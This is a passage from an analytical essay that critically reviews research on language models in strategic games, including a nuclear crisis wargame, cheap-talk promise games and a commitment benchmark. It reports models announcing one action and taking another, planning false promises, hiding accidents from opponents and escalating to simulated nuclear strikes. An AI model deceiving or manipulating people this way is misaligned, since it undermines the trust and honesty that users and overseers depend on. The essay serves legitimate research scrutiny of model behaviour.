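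Counting by game also makes a rare action look common. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that at most 11 percent of even the most aggressive model's actions were at or above 450.

### What the models announced and what they did

GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. Claude's signal-action gap also varied with the level of the action. These are the percentages of its actions that matched, fell below or exceeded its signal:

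| Claude's action | Matched | Fell below | Exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 200) | 84 | 13 | 3 |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27 | 3 | 70 |
| High (over 500) | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it once they were high, and he thinks it would have impressed Schelling. Some of Claude's explanations support this reading. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for his university's website, quotes Claude saying that a sudden nuclear escalation "exploits that miscalculation" by an opponent who expected restraint. On turn 40 of a game against GPT-5.2, Claude signaled 175 and acted at 850. An accident can't explain all of that gap, because it could add at most three rungs, and three rungs up from 175 is 450.

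The percentages exaggerate the pattern, though, because some of Claude's measured honesty at low levels comes from how matching is defined. An action matches a signal if it is within 50 points of it, and the rungs of the ladder are close together at the bottom and far apart at the top. A model that signals military exercises (40) and launches a full-scale assault (80) therefore counts as matching, while one that signals a tactical strike (450) and goes one rung higher (575) does not.

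Sorting the results by action has a similar effect. If a player's signals and actions differed at random, its highest actions would tend to exceed their signals, because sorting by action favors cases where the random difference was upward. Sorting by signal would bias the results in the opposite direction, so the case for a deliberate strategy would be much stronger if Claude's high signals were still followed by even higher actions.

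Accidents may have inflated the middle row too. If a model signaled 175 and chose 175, an accident that raised the action one rung would make it 250, which looks like a middle-level action that exceeded its signal. Payne doesn't say whether the table uses the action a model chose or the one that resulted, but elsewhere he lists the resulting action. Claude's overall rates imply that only about 45 of its roughly 190 actions were at 200 or above, so even ten accidents would make a real difference.

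A more basic problem with calling these gaps deception is that, according to the paper's detailed description of each turn, the opponent saw a signal only on the following turn, alongside the action it accompanied. By then the signal could no longer mislead anyone about that action. This description doesn't fit an earlier passage in the paper, which describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn.

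Claude may not have known about the delay. If it thought its opponent would read the signal in time, then announcing less than it planned to do was an attempt to deceive it, even though the attempt couldn't work. That would be evidence that Claude understood why someone might bluff, but poor evidence that its bluffs won games.

### The deadline and the final strike

In games against other models, Claude won all six open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Gemini won one of four open-ended games and three of eight with a deadline.

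GPT-5.2 also played very differently when games had a deadline. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, while the averages for Claude and Gemini hardly changed. It reached 450 in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. In the open-ended games, it had often accurately described its position as getting worse but kept holding back.

This could be a sensible response to incentives. In the earlier example of the disputed island, if the less interested government lost 50 instead of nothing by giving up the island, the risk of war it could accept would rise from about 9 to about 55 percent. A player that is behind on the last turn of a winner-take-all game is in a similar position. On the last turn of a 15-turn contest for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing and had no turns left, and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It chose a tactical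 strike and won.

But the deadline games also had different storylines from the open-ended ones, which were about alliances and rising powers. One deadline prompt warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said that success required "decisive nuclear action," while another said that defeat would end the nation's independence. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines. He argues that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, which suggests the deadline made the difference.

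The steady averages for Claude and Gemini support Payne's case, since stories frightening enough to make any model escalate should have affected them too. But GPT-5.2 might just be more sensitive to phrases like "existential threat." Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 still held back in earlier rounds of the imminent-attack story without an enforced deadline. That is the right comparison because the story is nearly the same, but he gives no counts for it.

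All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If deadlines had no effect on its chances, that would happen only about 3 percent of the time, so the small number of games is less of a worry than it might seem.

In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini each played a government fighting for survival. On turn 17 of 20, GPT-5.2 signaled an escalation level of 175 and acted at that level. On turn 18 it signaled 350 but acted at only 80. On turn 19 it signaled 725, and the paper lists its action as 1,000, strategic nuclear war. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for not following through and then exploited it to strike when its opponent least expected it.

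However, GPT-5.2 chose 725, exactly what it had signaled, and the accident rule pushed the action up three rungs to 1,000. Payne explains this in the text, but in some footnotes he still describes GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 called the strike a "controlled but decisive matching move" because it expected Gemini to expand its own nuclear attacks. Of the three turns, this one is a poor example of deception, since GPT-5.2 chose what it had announced.

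Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2, which had previously threatened more than it carried out. Gemini concluded that it was bluffing again and predicted an all-out conventional attack, so GPT-5.2's record probably helped it. But Payne quotes no explanation from an earlier turn in which GPT-5.2 described its restraint as cover, which would help show that it planned this. He says the pattern may not have been intentional.

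### Why threats rarely made anyone back down

Nuclear threats rarely worked in these games, at least by Payne's measure. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of the 268 actions at 125 or above, and after 18 percent of those at 450 or above. An appendix that seems to measure the same thing gives 14 percent for the second figure. Payne concludes that the models used nuclear weapons more for compellence (making an opponent give something up) than for deterrence (keeping it from doing something).

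The paper doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary conventional moves, so it is hard to interpret the 25 percent rate after nuclear threats. If the conventional rate was 10 percent, the threats were fairly effective, but if it was 40 percent, they backfired.

Payne's method of counting conditional threats raises another difficulty. Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of 285 such threats, and he treats the other 73 percent, when the opponent held its level or escalated, as failures. But a government that warns "if you advance, we will strike" has succeeded if the other side stays where it is.

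GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and, according to Payne, kept its actions closer to its warnings. Opponents wrote about this difference, but they de-escalated at similar rates, after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's. A player who distinguishes serious threats from empty ones should give way more often to the serious ones. Claude's 34 threats are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but there is no sign here that the models' opinions of each other's credibility affected their choices.

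The scoring rule probably explains much of the escalation. The higher action gained territory each turn, so a model that backed down from a nuclear threat lost territory at once and got nothing in return. In Schelling's theory, a threat works by changing what the other side decides to do, but in this game a threat could also win without persuading anybody. In one standoff, Claude was 3.98 points ahead when GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities. Claude never conceded anything, but GPT-5.2 won by knockout because the program awarded it the territory.

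The game limited strategic threats in only one way. If neither side had yet reached 450, the program scored a strategic threat as if it were a 350. This reduced the benefit of making the threat, but it also meant that using a tactical weapon first made later threats more valuable.

The same rule may explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, a finding Payne calls somewhat alarming. The mildest option the models chose was returning to the start line, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have taught them to escalate but not to give in, or that they think any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding didn't benefit them under the rule.

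Concessions scored lower than every other action, the players could not end the game by agreeing on a settlement, and the prompts described backing down as disastrous. In the alliance scenario, for example, looking weak would drive regional partners to the rival's side.

Payne also says the results confirm Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage. The game guaranteed this result, because its program gave territory to whichever side escalated more.

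### Accidents and shared risk

The accident rule came close to allowing what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, since any model that moved to 125 or above risked an accident. To use that risk deliberately, a model would have to know about it beforehand, and none of the scenario prompts in the paper mentions accidents or their odds. The standoff prompt comes closest, with a warning that a miscalculation could be catastrophic. The models also had to rate the risk of miscalculation every turn.

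Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Each time, the program told the affected model and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Several saw an advantage in staying silent. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident provided "a 'madman' window," because the opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini thought an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and planned to use that impression to keep its gains.

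Gemini's reasoning about what its opponent could see was clever, but it wasn't brinkmanship. Gemini wanted its opponent to mistake an accident for resolve. In Schelling's example of brinkmanship, a person rocking a boat wants the other passenger to see that it may tip over by accident. A model using that tactic might have announced that its last strike had gone further than it ordered and that the next one could too. The models had 46 chances to send such a message. Silence may have been the better choice, since an opponent might not have believed them, but the study contains no clear case of a model deliberately raising a shared risk.

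The players didn't fully share the risk. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the rules ended a game in mutual destruction only if both sides reached 1,000 on the same turn. To test for brinkmanship, an experimenter could tell both players the odds of an accident, make an accident ruinous for both, and check whether they stop escalating sooner when an accident is more likely.

The LessWrong critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents only made actions more severe and that the results count accidents as the models' behavior. It also suggests that Claude was lucky never to go past 850, which Payne treats as a limit Claude had learned. Claude deserves credit for never choosing anything higher, but it reached 850 ten times. If each of those had a 10 percent chance of an accident, with slips of one, two and three rungs equally likely,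 the chance of at least one strategic war would have been about 50 percent.

### Who brought up credibility?

Payne searched the models' reasoning for Schelling's ideas and found plenty.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% | 71% | 62% |
| References to credibility per game | 9.2 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Turns that treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 29% | 0% |

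Every turn, the program asked the models whether the opponent's signals matched its actions and whether it followed through on its threats. It also asked how well they and the opponent judged such things. He describes the models as bringing up credibility spontaneously, but their answers to these questions are weaker evidence of understanding than unprompted mentions would be.

The reputation for unpredictability also came from the prompt, which described Beta's leader as cunning and dramatic, with a habit of unpredictable behavior that kept adversaries guessing. Claude, playing Beta, wrote about using "my unpredictable reputation" on the first turn of one game, before it had done anything. Gemini, also on a first turn, referred to its "intuitive with bravado" style, the prompt's exact words for how the leader made decisions.

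Payne replies that some historical background is useful because it lets models draw on what they know. He also points out that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that the same descriptions produced very different play. GPT-5.2 never treated unpredictability as a strategy, so the prompt alone can't account for Gemini's interest in it. This is a good argument that the models weren't only following a script, but it doesn't establish that Gemini would have thought of the strategy without help. Separate results for games played as Alpha and as Beta would be more informative.

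The prompts may also have encouraged nuclear use. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Shall we play a game?* quotes a line from the game's public code telling the models that nuclear options required careful consideration but "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake." Newer models are sensitive to such wording. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasized coercion, and emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation. Payne's games were also all in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes.

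### What the critics dispute

In the best-known critique, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgment under pressure, so replacing the humans with language models is a category error. The result is evidence about language models, but very weak evidence about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, has similar doubts about models as stand-ins for people.

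Payne is more hopeful and thinks models could help researchers explore crises, if someone first works out where their reasoning does and doesn't resemble human reasoning. His own study can't do that, because no people played the same game. But this dispute matters little to the question of whether models understand commitment, since answering it requires data about the models themselves.

More importantly, Panda and Reddie think it unsurprising that models escalate, because the writing on nuclear strategy that models learned from is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on this material may write fluently about credibility because the strategists it learned from do.

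Training on this literature alone would not easily explain why GPT-5.2, which presumably learned from much of it, was so restrained without a deadline. Payne guesses that developers trained GPT-5.2 to avoid harm by rewarding answers that human raters preferred, and that a deadline can overcome this caution. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Panda and Reddie say he blames this kind of training for escalation, which is nearly the opposite of his proposal. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players and conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause is still unknown.

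The models may also have suspected that the crisis wasn't real. Several commenters in nick238's thread said that people would happily use nuclear weapons in a game, and one wouldn't have believed an experimenter who claimed the weapons were real. In an earlier simulation, described in a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, researchers told their agents that their actions would have real-world consequences, but a model can doubt that too. If the models treated the crisis as a game, their readiness to use nuclear weapons is weak evidence of what they would advise a real government to do. This is less of a problem for judging whether they understand strategy, because a person can know how to bluff at poker even when no money is at stake.

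Payne acknowledges that some of his broader conclusions rest on little evidence, since there were only 21 games. For example, he argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, based on one game in which two copies of Claude trusted each other's threats and fought to a finish in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and they avoided war for 40 turns.

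*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that open-ended wargames with language models are useful for exposing the models' failures but shouldn't yet guide policy. That seems a fair way to treat this study. The study's best evidence of strategic understanding is GPT-5.2's response to deadlines and the models' reasoning about how an opponent would interpret an accident. The evidence that they can make a threat believable is much weaker, because the rules gave them no way to bind themselves, and a model could choose any action on the ladder whatever it had announced.

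### From Chicken to nuclear war

These results look very different from the low risk-taking in Chicken without a story. Gemini 3 Flash offers the closest comparison. It was one of the models that mostly swerved in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, but in Payne's game it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 79 percent of its appearances and once chose to destroy the enemy's cities.

The nuclear story may not be what made Gemini reckless, because the payoffs in the crisis game also differed from those in Chicken. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight risks losing ten times what there is to win. In the crisis game, both sides could escalate for many turns without catastrophe, and the side that held back lost territory. A player with the same attitude to risk could reasonably swerve in Chicken and escalate in the crisis game. To measure the effect of the story, an experimenter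 would have to keep the escalation ladder and the scoring but replace the missiles with neutral labels like Affonso's J and F.

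## Public promises that can be broken without penalty

In Payne's crisis game, a model could announce one action and take another, but its opponent apparently read the announcement too late to act on it. In simpler games, players first announce their choices to everyone and then choose in private. The rules don't punish players for breaking their word, so the announcements are cheap talk.

In the Diner's Dilemma, five friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. But switching to the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to their share of the bill, so a self-interested diner orders it whatever the others do.

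Now suppose that all five promise to order the cheap dish. The promises change none of these numbers, so a diner who cares only about the payoffs should break them. A player who understands commitment knows that a promise that can be broken without penalty binds nobody, and should expect the other four to break theirs too. Breaking the promise therefore doesn't show that a player misunderstands commitment. Better evidence of understanding is whether players discount the promises they hear, and whether they make false promises only when someone might believe them.

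### Promises the researchers assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the Diner's Dilemma and five other games. Each game lasted one round and had three to five players.

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
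| El Farol Bar | Go out or stay home | 0 for staying home; 10 for going if fewer than half go, otherwise −5 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The player's catch, or 0 for everyone if the total exceeds three fish per player |
| Public Goods | Put 0 to 5 tokens in a pool | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pool |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the group's lowest effort, minus 2 times one's own |

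A program chose the promises for the models. It went through every strategically distinct combination of announcements, told the model what it and the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. The prompt told the model that its goal was to maximize its own payout. Each model answered five times, and its most common answer counted. Assigning the announcements gave every model the same chances to break its word, but it can't show whether a model expects others to believe its promises.

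On average, the models broke 56.6 percent of these promises, ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by how they affected the model and the group, assuming that the other players kept their word. In one example, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. The model has announced a catch of two and the others four each, so the lake will collapse if everyone keeps their promise.

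| Model's catch | Total catch | Model's payoff | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | Altruistic |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Win-win |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | Promise kept |
| 3 to 5 | 11 to 13 | 0 | None, since nothing changes |

A selfish deviation helps the model and hurts the group, like ordering the expensive dish after promising the cheap one. A sabotaging deviation helps neither. For example, if the others take eight fish, a model that promised to take one but takes two destroys the lake and loses its own catch.

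The models took 72.9 percent of opportunities for win-win deviations, 38.4 percent for selfish ones, 27.7 percent for altruistic ones and 19.3 percent for sabotaging ones. Shi and colleagues infer that most models are less willing to profit at others' expense. This doesn't follow for GPT-5, which took every profitable deviation in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, where the only profitable deviations were selfish. Some other games offered both selfish and win-win deviations, and a player who simply wanted the most points would often choose the win-win one.

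The overall rate also depends on which promises the program assigned. A self-interested diner always orders the expensive dish, so it breaks every promise to order the cheap one, and those make up half of its promises. In Public Goods, a self-interested player contributes nothing, which keeps only one of the six possible promises, so it breaks 83 percent of them. GPT-5's rates in these two games were 50 and 83 percent. Theory predicts these rates for a player who knows the promises aren't binding, but a model that didn't process the promises at all would have the same rates.

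A model that breaks more of its promises can also cooperate more. In the three-person Diner's Dilemma, where ordering the cheap dish is the cooperative choice, Llama 3.3 70B broke 67 percent of its promises and GPT-5 broke 50 percent. But Llama broke every promise to order the expensive dish, and it ordered the cheap one five times out of six, while GPT-5 never ordered the cheap one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have made a real mistake in the El Farol game. With three or four players, it broke every promise, going out when it had said it would stay home and staying home when it had said it would go, regardless of what the others had announced. If anything, a player that has announced it will go should go, because anyone who believes the announcement has a reason to stay away. The 56.6 percent average counts this behavior the same way as GPT-5's choice of the expensive dish.

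The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate how fully the models' explanations acknowledged breaking a promise. They conclude that most of the models broke promises without showing any awareness of it, which they call unreflective payoff optimization. By their counts, 54 percent of the explanations either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging a change. But such explanations made up the majority for only four of the nine models.

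A model might also leave out the announcement because it correctly judged that the announcement was irrelevant. The explanations aren't a reliable guide to the choices, either. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-30B announced 0 fish and took 5, though its explanation ended "Thus, 0 is optimal."

### Promises the models made themselves

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), let the models write their own promises. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the same six games in groups of five, for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after hearing the earlier ones, and then chose an action in private. The agents then saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Before the next round, each agent saw the ratings it had received, so a broken promise could have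 consequences even though the rules imposed none.

The table shows how often agents broke their promises when all five were copies of the same model. The figures in parentheses are the percentages of those broken promises that were already in the private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| El Farol Bar | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
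| Tragedy of the Commons | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29 (5) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Public Goods | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Weakest Link | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

Where agents broke nearly all their promises, they had planned more than 90 percent of the breaches. The paper says the same model ranges from perfect honesty to near-total deviation. No model's ten-round averages cover that range, but Claude's first-round rates do, since it broke none of its promises in Weakest Link and all of them in the Diner's Dilemma.

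Some of this variation makes strategic sense, because cheap talk can still be informative when the players' interests are close enough. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a draft master's thesis that covers these experiments, credits this result to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In Weakest Link, everyone earns 5 if all five players make full effort, and nobody gains by doing less. A player who expects the others to keep their promises of full effort therefore has no reason to break their own.

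The Claude agents kept all their promises in this game and earned 5 points each in every round. GPT-5.2 also kept most of its promises but didn't use them to reach an outcome that was better for everyone. It earned an average of only 0.62 points, which suggests that its groups settled on very little effort. They may have been cautious, since a player who makes full effort loses 10 points if even one other player makes none.

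Planning to break a promise isn't necessarily strategic. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents planned to announce the expensive dish and order the cheap one. They did this for ten rounds and earned 2.99 points each, almost the full cooperative payoff. GPT-5.2 promised the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. In the El Farol game, the Llama agents also planned to say they were going to the bar and then stay home, and they did so. This gained them nothing, because scaring others away from the bar helps only a player who then goes.

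### Did the planning step produce the plans?

The private planning step may itself have encouraged premeditation. The prompt asked each agent what it intended to do and, separately, what it would say in public, which suggested the two might differ. The program also showed the agent its plan again before the final choice. Shi's thesis makes a similar point when comparing this study with the one-round games: "When the protocol provides a stage for planning deception, agents use it."

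In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a follow-up on what the thesis calls strategic silence, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed this structure. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where the agents gathered resources and could write whatever messages they liked. The agents' goals were given as a story, and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Of the rounds with deception, only about 19 percent were premeditated when agents had the same goals, compared with about 80 percent when their goals competed.

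So premeditation didn't depend on the three-stage protocol, but it took a different form without it. Between 61 and 93 percent of the premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to withhold information. Competing agents also communicated less and hoarded resources. This behavior is reasonable among rivals who have little reason to believe one another, but an experiment that requires an announcement every round can't detect it.

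The model, the goals and the setting changed along with the protocol, so the comparison doesn't isolate the protocol's effect. Agents with the same goals sent deceptive messages more often than competing agents (28.7 percent compared with 21.7 percent), which is hard to explain as strategy. A better test would repeat the July games with the same models and leave out only the planning step.

### Do listeners discount promises?

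In the July results, agents relied too much on one another in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma. About 98 percent of the Llama agents promised to volunteer, but none did in any of the 20 groups, so every agent lost 5 points. The Claude agents also all lost 5 points, though only 60 percent had promised to volunteer.

Not volunteering pays off only if the chance that someone else will volunteer is above five in six. The Llama agents therefore acted as if they were at least that sure that someone else would keep the promise that each was about to break. Many had probably decided before hearing any promises, since Llama had already planned to break most of the promises it broke in this game. But an agent that didn't mean to keep its own promise should have doubted the four identical ones it heard. Copies of Gemma made a similar mistake in Chicken when each assumed that its opponent would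 reason differently. The Llama groups learned from the disaster, and in later rounds someone usually volunteered.

Claude was much better at discounting promises in the El Farol game when it played with four Llama agents. The Llama agents nearly always announced that they were going to the bar and then stayed home. A listener who believed them would expect a crowd, stay home too and earn nothing. When Claude announced last, it earned an average of 8.55 points out of 10, so it must have gone to the bar in at least 85 percent of rounds. GPT-5.2 earned 3.30 in the same position. Claude may have learned to discount the announcements by watching the Llama agents break their word, but using that experience is part of judging whether a promise is credible.

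Shi and colleagues give this result little attention. They describe the payoff gaps in El Farol as below 0.40 in the main text, but their appendix lists a gap of 8.51 between Claude and the Llama agents in these groups. They focus on the Diner's Dilemma, where a single Llama agent earned 0.82 points in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37 each. In a group with four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 points and the Claude agents earned 2.62 each.

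They attribute this to Llama treating announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. When others promise to order the cheap dish, Llama orders it too and ends up subsidizing their expensive dinners. The thesis reports gaps of up to 5.00 points, which is the maximum possible because all the diners pay the same share of the bill and the two dishes differ in value by 5. The largest average gap for this game in the July paper is 4.49, in favor of a single GPT-5.2 agent that announced last among four Llama agents.

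The details don't fit this explanation well. When the Llama agent announced first, the GPT-5.2 agents around it broke 79 percent of their promises, while the Claude agents broke only 14 percent. If false promises had misled Llama, it should have ordered the cheap dish more often with GPT-5.2. Judging by the payoffs, it instead ordered the cheap dish about 31 percent of the time with GPT-5.2 and 52 percent with Claude, whose agents mostly told it truthfully that they would order the expensive one.

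The all-Llama groups support the same conclusion, because their agents told one another that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. A simpler explanation is that Llama often orders the cheap dish whatever it hears. The gaps still show that some models lose badly to others in this game, but they are weak evidence that Llama takes promises literally.

### Do speakers expect others to believe them?

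In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, every agent in the all-Claude groups promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. In the second round, they broke only 6 percent of their promises. Their payoffs show that they still ordered the expensive dish almost every time, so they must have mostly stopped promising the cheap dish and announced the expensive one instead. Everyone had already seen the first promise broken, so there was little point in repeating it.

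In all ten rounds, the GPT-5.2 agents promised to order the cheap dish, although they rated their trust in one another at an average of only 1.17 out of 5. This wasn't irrational, since they lost nothing by promising. But it means that a model can constantly make false promises even when they are unlikely to fool anyone.

In Public Goods, by comparison, both models became more honest, breaking nearly all their promises in the first round and less than 10 percent in the last. GPT-5.2's average payoff ended up close to 5, which is what players earn when nobody contributes, so its agents were now truthfully announcing that they would contribute almost nothing. Claude's average payoff rose to 6.07, which implies an average contribution of about two tokens. Its agents had begun to make promises of cooperation that others could rely on.

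An earlier experiment, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), tested speakers' expectations more directly. Taylor and Bergen studied eight models that are now old, and published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Their main game was Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose A or B, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The model chose first, then sent its opponent a message in its own words, and the opponent chose last. The standard prompts did not instruct the model to deceive.

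In another version, the opponent had already chosen by the time the model sent its message, so a lie could no longer affect the result. The payoffs were the same. These are the numbers of trials, out of 144, in which the five models that responded most clearly misstated their own choice:

| Model | Opponent chooses after the message | Opponent has already chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 25 |
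| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 13 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 |

This is good evidence that these models lied more when a lie could influence someone. It is stronger evidence than a high rate of broken promises would be, because only the order of play changed and the models responded in the direction theory predicts. The other three models rarely lied in either version. Llama 3 70B's 25 remaining misstatements can't have helped it, and it made 32 more in a game where every payoff was zero, so some of its false messages were probably mistakes.

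But the lies could have worked only on a naive opponent. In Matching Pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a listener who understands the game should ignore any message about what the speaker has chosen. Taylor and Bergen showed that the models responded to whether an opponent could still act on a message, but didn't vary how much reason the opponent had to believe it.

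## Commitments that bind and threats that must be carried out

The promises in the Diner's Dilemma changed nothing because diners faced no penalty for breaking them. A commitment device changes the game before play begins. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) distinguishes devices that fix a player's action, as throwing out the steering wheel does, from devices that impose a penalty for breaking a promise.

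A player first agrees to pay a penalty if it makes a certain choice. The other player sees the agreement, both players choose, and someone with the power to collect the penalty does so if it is owed. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows one player's payoffs in this game with different penalties for defecting.

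| Choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no penalty | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, penalty of 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Defect, penalty of 3 | 2 | −2 |

Without a penalty for defecting, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. A penalty above 1 makes cooperating better against a defector, and a penalty above 2 makes it better against a cooperator as well. A penalty of 1.5 on both players turns the game into Chicken, because each player then does better by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector.

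If only A accepts a penalty of 3 for defecting, A will cooperate, and B, knowing this, will defect and get 5 while A gets 0. A should therefore make the penalty apply only if B accepts the same one. If both accept, each gets 3; otherwise each gets 1. A player who understands this commitment should care how large the penalty is, who has accepted it and whether anyone will enforce it.

### Told that the other side is bound

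*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, February 2026, since revised) tested commitments in stories about AI risks. The team started with 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involved strategic choices by several parties and matched them to six simple games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It then wrote a story for each match and graded the stories for realism and correct structure, and 1,535 remained after this check. In one story, a defense minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision.

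The 15 models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, four GPT-5 models, GPT-4o, two Gemini 3 models, Grok 4.1 Fast, and five open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model answered both sides of a story separately, so it in effect played against itself. In 39 percent of cases, its two answers did not produce the outcome with the highest total payoff. Models reached that outcome in 77 percent of the Chicken stories but only 47 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Theory predicts that a self-interested player will defect in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so the 39 percent isn't a rate of misunderstanding.

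For six models, the researchers then added a sentence or two describing one of five arrangements that might improve the outcome.

| Arrangement | What the model read | Reason for a self-interested player to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will cooperate | No |
| Contract | A legal agreement binds the other side to cooperate | No |
| Penalties | Either side will pay heavily for not cooperating | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
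| Payment | The other side will pay the model to cooperate | Yes, if the payment is large enough |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends cooperating | No |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 31%" is a rise of 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62 percent, and it came from the mediator. The mediator's recommendation binds nobody and changes no payoffs, so this gain is evidence that models follow respectable advice, not that they understand commitment. Contracts produced the smallest gain, 3 points. The penalties prompt is closest to the device described above, but it doesn't state the size of the penalty, so a model couldn't compare the penalty with the gain from defecting.

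The contract result may be the benchmark's best evidence of understanding, even though it looks like a failure. In Chicken, contracts raised the crash rate from 6 to 38 percent. The prompt told each driver that the other was legally obligated to swerve, and a driver who believes that should go straight. The crashes happened because the researchers told both drivers this but left both free to go straight.

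Messages raised the crash rate less, to 26 percent, which suggests that the models gave more weight to binding promises than to nonbinding ones. In this game, though, even a nonbinding promise to swerve is somewhat credible, because a driver who plans to go straight has no reason to make it.

Crashes may also explain why contracts raised the average so little. Chicken accounts for a quarter of the stories. If every additional crash replaced a good outcome, the crashes lowered the overall average by about 8 points, and contracts raised the average in the other games by about 11 points.

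### Contracts the models made themselves

Deciding whether to commit, and on what terms, is harder than responding to someone else's commitment. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, ran an early test with GPT-4 agents. In each round, a randomly chosen agent could propose that anyone who failed to cooperate pay the others a certain amount. The agents voted on the proposal, and if it passed, the program collected the payments.

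The paper gives an example of a Prisoner's Dilemma about setting prices, with a $15 penalty for breaking the contract. Cheating on a cooperative partner would earn $30, or $15 after the penalty, which is less than the $20 from keeping the contract. This reasoning is correct, and any penalty above $10 would have been enough.

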